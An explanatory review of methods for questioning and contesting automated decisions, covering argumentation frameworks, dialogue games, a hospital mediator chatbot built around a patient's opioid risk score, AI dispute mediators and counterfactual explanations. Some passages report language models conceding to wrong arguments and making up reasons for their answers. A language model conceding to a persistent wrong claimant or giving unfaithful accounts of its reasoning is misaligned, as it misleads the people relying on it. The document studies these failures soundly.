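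Suppose the agency now says the document is a forgery, the father says it is genuine, and neither has further evidence. These two arguments attack each other, so every argument in the framework has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. The method therefore accepts neither the refusal nor the father's answer to it. Someone still has to decide whether he gets paid in the meantime, and that depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the mathematics does not determine.

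The method also takes the attacks as given. If an official records that a photocopy does not count as a trust document, that removes the attack from d to c, and the same calculation upholds the refusal. Whoever draws the graph therefore has much power over the outcome. But the father can at least see where the official used that power, and he can dispute the rule about photocopies by adding a further argument.

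### Questioning an opaque system

*Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) combines a dialogue game with an argumentation framework to audit models whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. An "investigator" program opens a topic, and a "suspect" program asserts everything it can about it and then closes. These are the only three moves. Because most models cannot take part in a dialogue, the suspect is a wrapper that runs the model and describes the results in the terms of the auditor's policy.

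The method was demonstrated on a program that recommends films. The policy required that a user who entered an independent action film directed by a woman get recommendations covering at least ten genres, even though the training data contained few such films. Each assertion paired an input with a description of the output, such as "high variety". Two assertions attacked each other if their inputs were similar but their descriptions differed.

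In the dialogue about films directed by women, the suspect made ten assertions, but the grounded extension contained only three of them. For each of the other seven, a similar film had produced a different level of variety, so the investigator could not conclude that the recommender treated such films consistently.

A benefits auditor might use the same method to check whether an agency's software treats similar trustees alike. The answer would depend heavily on how the auditor defined "similar". The auditor would also have to compare the software's behaviour with the policy, since software that wrongly refused every trustee would still be consistent.

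Aler Tubella and colleagues offer definitions and this one demonstration, on a small part of the film data. They do not test how often the method detects violations. The suspect's assertions accurately describe the model's outputs because the wrapper runs the model, but they contain no reasons. Nobody can ask why in this dialogue, and the father could not ask his first question.

### Tracing a decision to its source

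A questioner can trace the reasons for some programs' actions. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent, for example, chooses its actions from a library of plans. Each plan has a priority and a list of beliefs the agent must hold before it can use the plan. The agent takes in new information, selects the highest-priority plan whose conditions are met, carries it out and repeats the cycle. A step-by-step trace of this cycle records why the agent acted.

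*Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) presents a game for two participants who may have different ideas of what a BDI agent's trace contains. One participant asks why the agent did or did not do something at a certain time, and the other answers with a plan. If asked why the agent selected that plan, the other participant gives a set of beliefs. The reason for a belief is either an observation or an earlier plan. At each step the questioner may accept the answer, ask for the reason behind it, or object, for example by saying that another plan had priority.

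In one example, the questioner asks why a planetary rover did not drive on to its destination. The participants agree that the rover had reached a waypoint and had the goal of continuing, but they disagree about the terrain. The questioner thought it was still safe, while the rover had just observed that it was not. In another example, a robot at a site such as a nuclear waste store inspects barrels when the questioner expected it to inspect a wall. The questioner believed that walls had priority, but the robot's program gave both tasks the same priority.

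Dennis and Oren prove several properties of the game. A participant always has a legal reply to a move that needs one. Every dialogue ends, because each chain of reasons goes back in time and the trace has a beginning. If the participants disagree about which action the agent took, at least one legal dialogue reveals a difference in plans, priorities or observations behind the disagreement.

Despite that last result, participants can take a long time to find the difference. Many permitted dialogues stray from the point, and Dennis and Oren chose their printed examples because those "make sense". They also propose a strategy in which participants question whatever they disagree with, which keeps the dialogue more focused.

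The proofs depend on participants being honest. A participant may assert only what its own trace contains, but the game does not check that replies reflect the agent's real reasoning. Dennis and Oren also assume that nobody forgets a belief or misapplies a rule. They tested the game on two programs, one labelled "human", and no people took part.

The game has no move for retracting a belief, and it can identify a disagreement but not resolve it. If the benefits software were a BDI agent, the father could usefully trace the refusal to the missing trust document. He could not then supply the document, because the dialogue covers only what has already happened.

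A survey in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) suggests what people might want from such answers, although it tested a different method of explanation. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included what the agent valued as well as what it believed and wanted. The survey also found evidence that explanations citing a single factor are too short. In their rules, Dennis and Oren let a participant give the beliefs behind a plan one at a time or all together, and they leave the question of which works better to future experiments.

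### Inquiry among experts

Shaheen and colleagues designed their game for doctors who have to agree on a diagnosis. They drew up requirements, such as equal participation and a way to resolve disagreements, from 14 medical papers on how such consultations succeed or fail. The game has separate moves for three kinds of question. Doctors ask for an explanation when they accept a diagnosis but do not see the reason for it, a justification when they do not accept it, and clarification when they do not understand a term.

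Several of the rules would suit a benefits dispute. A participant who cannot justify a statement must retract it. Anyone asked a question must answer it before making any other move. The dialogue ends only when everyone consents, and a participant who refuses can point to an unanswered statement. An agency that followed these rules could not send the father a standard letter instead of a reply.

The rule about silence would suit him much less. When the dialogue ends, the game treats participants as accepting every statement they did not challenge. Shaheen and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts are assertive and cooperative. They admit that an unassertive participant might end up committed to a statement that contradicts their own knowledge. A claimant who does not understand half of a refusal letter is unlikely to challenge each sentence of it.

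A poor record of a discussion could cause problems even for experts. Shaheen and colleagues imagine three doctors discussing whether to order a hormone test. One doctor gives reasons against the test, another says "Okay", and they close the discussion. If the rules allowed this, the test would remain on the official list of agreed recommendations because nobody had formally questioned it. The game therefore requires the objecting doctor to ask for the reasons behind the test first, which makes the discussion longer but takes the test off the list.

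Six final-year medical students in Barcelona tried the game in groups of three. They had 30 minutes to discuss a patient with a thyroid disorder, using a web application whose drop-down menu offered only the permitted moves. In interviews afterwards, students said the menu made it easier to ask one another for clarification. One liked that it had no blunt "I disagree" option, which might have felt like a personal attack.

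These are opinions about usability from a very small group. The study did not measure whether the game led to better diagnoses, and the students had no authority over one another. The game's rules are also less demanding than those of Dennis and Oren's game, since a statement or explanation need only be relevant to the topic. A doctor could guess a diagnosis and then give a plausible justification, which the game would record as if it had been the actual reason.

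### Arguments written by language models

Until recently, someone had to write out the arguments and attacks by hand before a computer could evaluate them. Language models can now extract both from ordinary text. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) recommend that a language model propose the arguments and a conventional program calculate which of them to accept. Each argument should link to its source text so that a reader can spot invented ones. If a doctor adds that a patient cannot tolerate a drug, the program recalculates the recommendation.

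Such systems often give arguments numerical strengths and let them support as well as attack one another. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents *ArgEval*, which works this way. A language model reads clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and writes arguments for and against each treatment. It gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 and notes which patients the argument applies to. When a doctor enters a patient's details, the system removes the arguments that do not apply and calculates a final score for each treatment.

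The calculation first combines the strengths of all the attackers, v₁, v₂ and so on, into a single number, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and does the same for the supporters. Call the results *att* and *sup*, and let v₀ be the base score of the argument under attack. Its final strength is then:

- v₀ − v₀(*att* − *sup*), if the attackers are stronger;
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(*sup* − *att*), if the supporters are stronger;
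- v₀, if they are equal.

Suppose the agency gives "refuse" a starting strength of 0.5, the size of the father's savings supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the trust document attacks it with a strength of 0.9. Its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so he narrowly wins. If the language model had given the document a strength of 0.6, the final strength would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and he would have lost. In Dung's framework, one undefeated attack is enough to defeat the refusal, however large his savings are. Scores make sense for a choice between treatments, where doctors have to weigh benefits against risks, but they are a poor fit for an eligibility rule under which a valid document should be decisive.

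Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients and compared its scores with labels based on an oncologist's rules. The best version matched 88% of the labels, about the same as a language model that answered the question directly. Other versions did much worse, and the worst matched 44%.

They also tested contestation, starting with a version that matched 80% of the labels. For one patient, it favoured a course of radiotherapy that was too intensive and did not account for surgery being unsuitable for a tumour in the thalamus. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two patient characteristics. The share of matching labels across all the patients then rose to 88%.

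Dejl and colleagues call this global contestation, because a correction prompted by one case changes how others are treated. Correcting only the father's file would get him his benefit, but correcting the rule about trusts would also help the next trustee, who might never have complained. Of these systems, this one comes closest to guaranteeing that a mistake will not recur. But a mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so the agency would have to decide who may make corrections. Dejl and colleagues chose the case and made the corrections themselves, and no doctor or patient has yet used the system in a study.

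ArgEval's explanations are described as faithful by construction, since the displayed arguments and scores are the ones that produce the recommendation. This is true of the calculation but not of the language model's choice of 0.9 or 0.6 for a particular argument. The graph gives no reason for that choice, so someone who contests a score can replace it but cannot learn from the graph where it came from.

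Language models can also abandon a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one, which matters for the moves of conceding and retracting. *Who Flips?* (2026) treats this as a distinct failure and proposes a way to measure it. A benefits chatbot with this weakness might concede to a persistent claimant who is wrong, then retract the concession when an official objects. The proposal by Vasileiou and colleagues offers some protection, because the separate program determines which arguments stand. They leave several basic questions open, including who starts the dialogue, how the parties settle a disagreement and when they should stop. They also ask whether people would need more time to check the arguments than to make the decision themselves.

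### When to open an inquiry and what to keep for it

All these protocols begin after someone has decided to ask a question. Cranefield and Oren consider what software agents would need to do before then to give accounts to one another or to people. They propose a research agenda and have not built or tested such an agent.

They would open an inquiry only when a result is unacceptable, not whenever it could have been better. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes, a passenger who arrives after 25 has no complaint. One who arrives 31 minutes late might have a complaint, but would have to decide whether it was worth pursuing. It probably would be if the delay made her miss an expensive flight. An organisation's rules might also require an inquiry regardless of the trouble or expense.

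Weighing costs against benefits is reasonable for a passenger, who bears the costs and gets the benefits. It would be a bad way for a benefits agency to handle complaints against itself, because the agency pays for the inquiry while the father gets most of the benefit. Many claims are also too small to justify an inquiry individually, even when the same fault affects thousands of people. Cranefield and Oren count benefits to the wider public, but concede that estimating these would often require speculation.

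Once an inquiry is open, the agent has to decide what counts as an account. It could hand over its entire record, but few people would have the time or skill to analyse it. Cranefield and Oren would prefer a summary that answers the question, which the two sides then refine through further questions, including what-if questions and requests for reasons. How an agent should choose the right level of detail is an open problem. A summary could also let the agent or its designer leave out something embarrassing, so the questioner needs a way to access the full record.

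Cranefield and Oren call that record a trace. For each task, it should contain:

- the relevant facts at each point where the agent made a decision;
- the options it considered, the one it chose and the justification;
- the results it observed.

They distinguish the trace from general information about how the agent works, such as its library of plans. In the father's case, the trace would include the balance the software used and its date, the version of the savings rule, and the software's unsuccessful search for a trust document. If the agency had kept only the balance and the refusal, it could truthfully tell him that his savings exceeded the limit, but not that a single document would change the outcome.

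Nobody can know in advance everything a future questioner will consider relevant. The agent and the questioner may disagree about it, events outside the agent's control may turn out to matter, and a fuller record may expose other people's private information. Cranefield and Oren suggest that there may be no provably correct choice of what to keep, and that an organisation might have to decide by its own norms. An agency facing complaints would then be writing the rules for the evidence against itself. A regulator would be better placed to set a minimum, and to require the agency to make the record at the time of the decision and leave it unaltered, so that the father could compare what the agency tells him with what its software did.

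## A prototype that puts questions and complaints to an organisation

Rules for a dialogue are of little use to someone who cannot find anyone at the organisation to talk to. The Edinburgh project's mediator agent, a chatbot run by the organisation, is meant to help with this. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, who include Vallor and Vierkant, presented it in a six-page workshop paper in October 2023. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, get the organisation to investigate harmful actions, and obtain restitution where appropriate.

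### The three stages

The dialogue starts with an explanation. The agent gives the organisation's reasons and checks what it has on record about the person, who can correct any reason that relies on a wrong or outdated fact. If the agent lacks a reason, it searches the organisation's databases or asks a member of staff or the system's developers.

The next stage, the action update, begins when the person asks the organisation to change what it did. If she says that the decision relied on wrong information, the organisation can check this and change the decision. The dialogue then returns to the explanation stage, where she can question the new decision. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues want her and the organisation's representatives to decide together whether to make the change, while the agent only helps them talk. In practice the organisation makes the final decision, since it may refuse a change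 as too expensive. A change may also come too late to help, for example after a bank has failed to detect a fraud. In both cases the dialogue skips to the remedy stage.

Otherwise, a person reaches the remedy stage by asking for a remedy after seeing the explanations. The remedy might be money, a promise to change the algorithm so that it does not harm others in the same way, or a combination of remedies. Depending on the implementation, the agent either makes an offer for her to accept or reject, or lets the two sides negotiate. If she rejects an offer, the agent contacts a member of staff. She can also ask for a human at any stage.

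The design goes further than most explanation systems because it includes changing the decision and repairing the harm. But nobody from outside the organisation takes part. In Bovens's terms, the organisation is the actor and also judges its own conduct. A person who rejects its final offer would still need an ombudsman or a court.

### Finding someone to answer

The agent uses a specification from the organisation, which lists its roles and the people who hold them, to determine whom to ask. The project also designed an ontology, a formal, machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues say only that theirs defines the relations between the actors. A hospital's ontology, for example, might state that a pharmacist maintains the prescription records and that a consultant can resume a treatment. The agent could then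 send a complaint about a wrong prescription to the pharmacist and a request for treatment to the consultant.

This list of roles is technically simpler than the chatbot but may matter more. Part of the vulnerability gap is that a harmed patient does not know whom to call. A hospital that writes such a specification has to decide beforehand who will answer her. The hospital could still name a junior employee with no power to change anything.

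Hatherall and colleagues hoped that the agent would also give faster and more consistent answers and make it easier to find where a system fails. If fifty patients reported the same fault, someone at the hospital could spot the pattern by reading the agent's records.

### From a patient's words to an action

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues built the chatbot with Rasa, an open-source Python library. Rasa sorts each message into one of a fixed set of "intents", which are the things a user might be trying to do. The designers write sample messages for each intent, train Rasa to recognise similar ones, and pair the intent with an action. Their examples come from the case of a patient whose hospital stopped her opioids:

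| Message | Intent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "why did you stop my treatment?" | `ask_treatment_stop` | Give the reason for stopping treatment |
| "what do you mean I have addiction risk?" | `why_at_risk` | Give the reason for the risk rating |
| "how did you calculate my risk score?" | `ask_score_system` | Explain the score |
| "this information is wrong" | `state_wrong_info` | Handle the report of wrong information |
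| "i accept the offer." | `accept_remedy` | Accept the remedy |
| "connect me to a representative." | `ask_human_assistance` | Connect the patient to a person |

Rules and stories determine the chatbot's next action. A rule always gives the same response to an intent, such as returning a greeting. A story is a sample conversation from which Rasa learns a plausible order of moves. An action may send a fixed sentence or look something up.

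This makes the chatbot predictable. Its designers choose what each action does, so it is unlikely to invent a reason for the hospital's decision, although it will repeat a mistake in the hospital's records. However, someone has to write new intents for each kind of dispute. Those in the table would not help the father with his daughter's trust money. The message "this information is wrong" also does not specify which information is wrong, so a person may have to work that out.

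### What happened to Kathryn

The patient, Kathryn, is a real person whose story Maia Szalavitz reported in *WIRED* in 2021. She has endometriosis, which causes her severe abdominal pain. During a hospital stay, staff were giving her opioids until one of them told her, without explanation, that she would receive no more. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, recounts that the hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, and that her gynaecologist stopped treating her because of her high risk score. Nobody had told her that software was involved. According to Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, she later discovered that opioids for her sick dogs were recorded under her own name, which had raised the score.

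The score came from NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product. American states and territories keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and NarxCare searches them for signs of misuse. In *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues (2025) report that 52 of the 54 state and territorial programmes used it by 2025. They also note a lack of rigorous independent studies of whether it works.

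Kathryn would have needed answers from several organisations:

- The hospital had stopped the treatment and could resume it.
- Bamboo Health knew how its software turned prescriptions into a score, but kept the formula secret.
- The state ran the database of prescriptions.
- Pharmacies and other healthcare providers supplied the records, so one of them had presumably entered the dogs' medicine under her name.

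Each of them could refer her to another. Bamboo Health says its scores are "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making", which makes the refusal the doctor's responsibility. Pozzi objects that doctors who prescribe opioids to a high-scoring patient risk losing their licences as overprescribers. Oliva (2022), in *Dosing Discrimination*, adds that most states require prescribers to check the database, and that the US Drug Enforcement Administration uses it to find doctors to investigate. A doctor might therefore refuse opioids to protect herself, and the vendor could still truthfully say that she was free to prescribe them.

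### The conversation Kathryn never had

In the demonstration, Kathryn contacts a hospital that has the chatbot. The chatbot greets her, suggests questions and answers the ones she selects. When she says that the prescription information is wrong, it connects her to a human representative. She asks the hospital to change its decision, and the hospital checks the information and resumes her treatment. She then asks for a remedy and accepts the hospital's offer, which Keküllüoğlu and colleagues do not specify.

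The real Kathryn had no way to make anyone answer her, and the script leaves out several of her difficulties. In the script, everyone already knows that an autonomous system was behind the decision. The real Kathryn did not know this when she lost her treatment, so she would have had no reason to ask a chatbot about a risk score.

A real hospital would also struggle to explain how the software calculated the score. Bamboo Health did not share the formula for its overdose risk score with journalists, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. The hospital could list some of the factors, such as the number of doctors and pharmacies a patient has used, but could not say how much each one counted.

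Resuming the treatment would not have corrected the state's database. Unless someone removed the dogs' prescriptions from Kathryn's record, the next hospital would see the same high score. The chatbot's specification lists roles inside one organisation, so it might not include anyone who could correct the error at its source. To help her fully, the hospital would need agreements with the vendor, the state and the pharmacies about who responds to such complaints.

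Even so, Kathryn's case is easy, because a dog's medicine on a patient's record is clearly a mistake. Elizabeth Amirault, another patient, told KFF Health News that a nurse practitioner in Indiana refused to give her narcotics in August 2022 because her score was too high. Unlike Kathryn, she received an explanation immediately. She believes the software counted her illnesses, operations and many doctors against her, though all of those facts may have been accurate.

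Oliva cites a study in which cancer patients made up 20% of the people whom monitoring programmes are most likely to flag as "doctor shoppers". Cancer patients routinely see several specialists, and they would need to dispute the rule that treats this as suspicious. But Keküllüoğlu and colleagues work through only one ground for changing a decision, which is that the information behind it is wrong or outdated. An agent that handled Kathryn's complaint perfectly might therefore be unable to help with Amirault's.

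### What the prototype leaves untested

The demonstration shows that the three stages can be programmed for one case. The hospital is imaginary, and its staff reply promptly and have the power to resume treatment and offer a remedy. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues report no trial with patients or organisations. They set no deadline for a human reply and do not say what the agent should do if none comes. The "give a reason or retract" rule from dialogue games would have been useful here. For example, the hospital might have to resume the treatment if nobody defended the decision within a day.

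Keküllüoğlu and colleagues planned to cover more kinds of dispute, run simulations with different users and harms, and hold workshops with companies and developers. A later study, *Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), instead examined what people expect of mediator agents and whether such agents affect trust in the organisations that use them. Explanations and offers of remedy through an agent made no difference to trust.

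That result is disappointing for a project meant to build trust through answers, but it is not necessarily bad for accountability. A chatbot gives people no good reason to trust a hospital more unless they know that the hospital acts on complaints. The finding does not show whether hospital staff would answer the agent's messages.

Replacing Rasa with a language model would let the chatbot handle complaints its designers had not anticipated, but the chatbot might also offer a remedy that the hospital had never approved. Some newer conversational systems avoid this problem by leaving out remedies. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), for example, describes a recruitment system in which several software agents explain hiring decisions to job applicants, compare their profiles with particular vacancies and suggest improvements. This helps applicants with recourse, but an applicant whom the employer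 wrongly rejected would need something closer to the Edinburgh design.

### Automated mediators in other disputes

Online dispute resolution, in which people settle legal disputes through a website, has a longer practical record. Quebec's consumer protection authority uses a platform called PARLe-OPC, where the parties first negotiate and can then bring in a mediator. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) reports that 70% of the platform's cases end in a settlement, 45% through negotiation and 25% through mediation. These disputes are real, unlike the one in the Edinburgh demonstration, but the settlement rate does not show whether consumers got what the law entitled them to.

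Westermann and colleagues built an experimental platform that adds GPT-4 to this kind of process. GPT-4 can draft messages for a human mediator, who may edit them before sending, or intervene by itself when a dispute is too small to justify paying a mediator. It also looks for inflammatory words in the parties' messages and suggests politer versions. In one example, someone swears at the recipient for doing nothing about a water leak and threatens to go to court. GPT-4 rewrites this as a reminder about the leak and a wish to find a solution before considering legal action.

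The polite version might well get the leak fixed sooner. But it omits the accusation that the recipient did nothing, as well as most of the anger, which Vallor and Vierkant would want the recipient to face. The platform lets the writer send the original message. Westermann and colleagues tried the platform on sample disputes and call for considerable study before anyone lets the model mediate alone.

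A different approach uses language models to simulate the whole mediation. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts compared simulated mediations with human ones in 20 disputes. They judged the two equal on the legality of the proposed solution 95% of the time. This is some evidence that a model can propose lawful terms, but much weaker evidence that real people would accept them, because a simulated party loses nothing by agreeing to a bad offer.

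In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an automated mediator in an experiment with 164 people. Each person played an online seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The two sides disagreed about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted about each other. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and others had an AI mediator. For the AI mediator, a small model rated how much the dispute needed an intervention after each message, and a larger model wrote one if the rating was above seven out of ten.

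The sellers' negative emotion fell from an average of 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators produced no significant fall. The emotion scores came from another language model, which agreed with human raters only moderately about anger and hardly at all about fear or sadness. The AI mediator did not clearly produce more settlements. A participant walked away from 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences were not statistically significant. An organisation might welcome calmer complainants even if it conceded nothing to them.

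Hale and Gratch instructed their mediator to be neutral and gave it both sides' priorities. Despite its name, the Edinburgh agent is in a different position because the hospital runs it, supplies its information and decides which staff it can contact. A patient might reasonably want someone independent to check how the agent handles her complaint.

The disputes also differ in whether both sides have something to trade. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, and the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs. Trade-offs suit a buyer and a seller who can each withdraw a bad review. Kathryn had nothing to offer the hospital in exchange for her treatment, and she should not have had to bargain to get her dogs' medicine off her record.

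## Whether a system's answers are true and help people find errors

The Edinburgh chatbot recognises only the kinds of question its designers anticipated. A bank that wants to explain a statistical model needs something more flexible, such as a conversational layer. This is a program that interprets a question, runs an explanation method on the model, and puts the result into words.

Errors can occur at any of these steps. Suppose the applicant asks, "What if I hadn't missed those payments?" The program might interpret this as a question about everyone who has missed no payments, and give her an accurate figure for that group instead of for her. It might interpret the question correctly but use a method that approximates the model badly for someone with her income. Or it might calculate the right result but then tell her she will get the loan if she pays on time from now on, which the calculation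 did not show. She sees only the final answer, which may sound just as convincing when it is wrong.

The middle step can use any of several explanation methods. Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to the output. A what-if query changes one or more inputs and runs the model again. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that changes the output. Finding it requires searching through many what-if cases, and someone has to define "nearest".

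### Several true explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank calculates its score with a very simple formula and approves any loan that scores at least 1:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.6 × missed payments

The applicant earns $30,000 and has two missed payments on her record. Her score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the bank refuses the loan. It tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned $14,000 more. This is true, since an income of $44,000 would bring her score to 1. But both missed payments belong to someone else with her name. Without them she would have scored 1.5 and got the loan on her present income. She cannot tell this from the counterfactual, and she might spend years trying to earn more because of a clerical error.

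At least three changes would have reversed the refusal:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| She earns $14,000 more | 1.0 |
| She earns $2,000 more and has one missed payment fewer | 1.0 |
| She has no missed payments | 1.5 |

Which change is nearest depends on how the program compares missed payments with dollars of income. If one missed payment counts as $20,000, the nearest change is the $14,000 rise in income. At $10,000 it is the combined change, and at $1,000 it is the removal of both missed payments. The bank's formula does not determine this exchange rate. Designers concerned with recourse may also exclude features that people cannot change, such as past missed payments. The search would then recommend a higher income to every applicant whose payment record was wrong.

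Feature attribution would at least include the payments, but many methods also require a choice, because they compare the applicant with a baseline. Her score is 1.7 lower than that of someone who earns $40,000 and has missed no payments, with 1.2 of the difference coming from the missed payments and 0.5 from income. It is 2.1 lower than that of someone who earns $60,000 and has missed one payment, with 1.5 coming from income and only 0.6 from the payments. Both calculations are correct, but if the bank's letter gave only the main factor, she would learn about the payments only if the bank used the first baseline.

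### Which mistakes a counterfactual exposes

Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, and a bank can generate them without revealing how its model works. Wachter and colleagues, whose 2017 paper made counterfactuals popular, suggested that they could help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote examine that suggestion by asking what a counterfactual would reveal about different kinds of mistake. They set a fairly low standard. The information must show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, but it need not prove that the decision was wrong.

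Counterfactuals do best at exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, that alone may be grounds for a complaint. The situation of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was harder. A lawsuit alleged that personality tests had excluded him from low-skilled service jobs because of his condition, and that the tests were irrelevant to those jobs. To have a case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his result but did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to show that his work was unaffected, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have such evidence.

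A rejection may also depend on a combination of features. A Black woman might still have been rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but accepted if she were both. Ruling out discrimination would require checking every combination. Three suspect features with two values each give seven alternatives to the applicant's actual combination, and ten give 1,023. The employer has no incentive to base its explanation on an alternative that would embarrass it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the selective use of convenient explanations "explanation hacking", and they recommend giving people the explanation that best conveys why the decision went as it did. Huang and Grote reply that this is too limited, because an applicant who would have succeeded with a different race should be able to contest a rejection even if race was not the main reason for it.

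A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat. Linking his diet to fatigue is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of patients, he has a good argument that he belongs to the other 5%. However, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia and his own disorder to make that argument.

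Counterfactuals are worst at exposing mistakes in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the mistake only if the bank happened to tell her what ratio it required, because she could then calculate that hers was already low enough. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could show her its record, ask whether it was right, and run her application again if it was not. This requires no explanation method, and it would also work for the loan applicant, who would immediately see two missed payments that were not hers.

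Most of these cases are invented, and Huang and Grote do not estimate how common each kind of mistake is. Their advice about checking records does not depend on how common the mistakes are, because a bank can follow it cheaply for everyone.

### Letting the applicant choose the questions

For mistakes that are not in the record, Huang and Grote propose the repeated queries described earlier, which also let the applicant use facts that only she knows. Behm might have asked whether a better personality score would have got him the job, and then whether being of a different race would have. He would not have had to read true but irrelevant explanations, such as that a doctorate would have got him the job.

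People contesting a decision will not always know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own habits but not which of them could be the cause until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest that a case worker could help in the same way, for example by noticing that Behm's medical history might have affected his test. A case worker who had handled similar complaints would also know where a particular model tends to fail. This would be expensive, and they acknowledge that counterfactuals would lose much of their cost advantage. A cheaper aid would be a public summary of the features that usually affect the model's output most.

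The system has to limit the number of queries because people could use them to copy the model or infer private information. If the bank returned a score, anyone who knew that the loan formula was linear could work it out from three well-chosen queries. If the bank returned only "approved" or "refused", this would take longer but would still be feasible. For example, if the income at which a refusal becomes an approval lay between $30,000 and $94,000, six queries could locate it to within $1,000. Real models are much more complicated, but people could pool their queries. A limit also makes errors harder to find, because an applicant with five queries, say, has to choose between testing her most plausible suspicions and trying a wide range of features, and she may use all five without finding a mistake that exists.

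### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presented an early program that let people question a model freely. TalkToModel works with any model that classifies rows of a table, such as patients or borrowers. In one conversation, a user questioning a model that predicts diabetes asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by ten. TalkToModel replies that the model would predict diabetes for 69.9% of them, up from 53.2%. The user can then ask a follow-up question about "these people".

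In Slack and colleagues' system, a language model translates the user's question into a command in a small programming language, and it can produce only commands that the program is able to run. Such a command may still answer a different question from the one the user asked. In tests, the best version produced exactly the right command for 64% of questions about credit, 66% about reoffending and 77% about diabetes. It did much worse when a question required a combination of operations that was not in its training data, with 24% correct for reoffending and about half for diabetes.

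TalkToModel runs several feature attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, and picks the most faithful. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near a particular case. SHAP divides the prediction among the features by calculating what each one adds to different combinations of the others. To compare the methods, TalkToModel makes small random changes to the features that each ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. If it hardly moves, those features cannot have mattered much. The chosen method is the best of those available for that case, but it may still be poor.

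TalkToModel then inserts the results into sentences its designers wrote. Slack and colleagues preferred this to free text because a language model might invent information.

A study of 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. Of the questions they completed, the health workers got 92% right with TalkToModel and 66% with the dashboard. The machine learning group got all of theirs right with TalkToModel and 63% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

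This is good evidence that people can get facts about a model more easily by asking for them, but it is not evidence that they can find a wrong decision. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. No participant had to notice that a patient's record was wrong, and none of TalkToModel's operations could have checked that.

### Whether language models explain themselves faithfully

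Language models, like people, sometimes make up their reasons. This is a risk in having them write explanations as well as interpret questions, even though present-day models understand questions far better than the one in TalkToModel. When a model gives its reason as a counterfactual, a researcher can test it by making the suggested change and asking again.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk for a patient, with the explanation that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. If the model still predicts a high risk at 110, the explanation was false. The leading models passed this test almost every time, but with much larger changes than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, they found a trade-off between keeping the change small and changing the answer.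 Telling the loan applicant that she would be approved if she earned $500,000 more would be true but useless, while the more encouraging figure of $5,000 would be false because it would raise her score only to 0.55.

Larger models seem to be better at showing what would change their answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence followed from another, and then edited the text to change their own judgement. The larger models succeeded substantially more often and were more likely to edit the words that had mattered to their original judgement. Kalyvas and colleagues still recommend checking such explanations. The models they tested are far behind today's best, and the tasks were simpler than a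 credit decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test. An observer sees a model's answer to a question and predicts its answer to a slightly different question, once with the model's explanation and once without. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The paper finds that language models' explanations of their own answers do improve these predictions.

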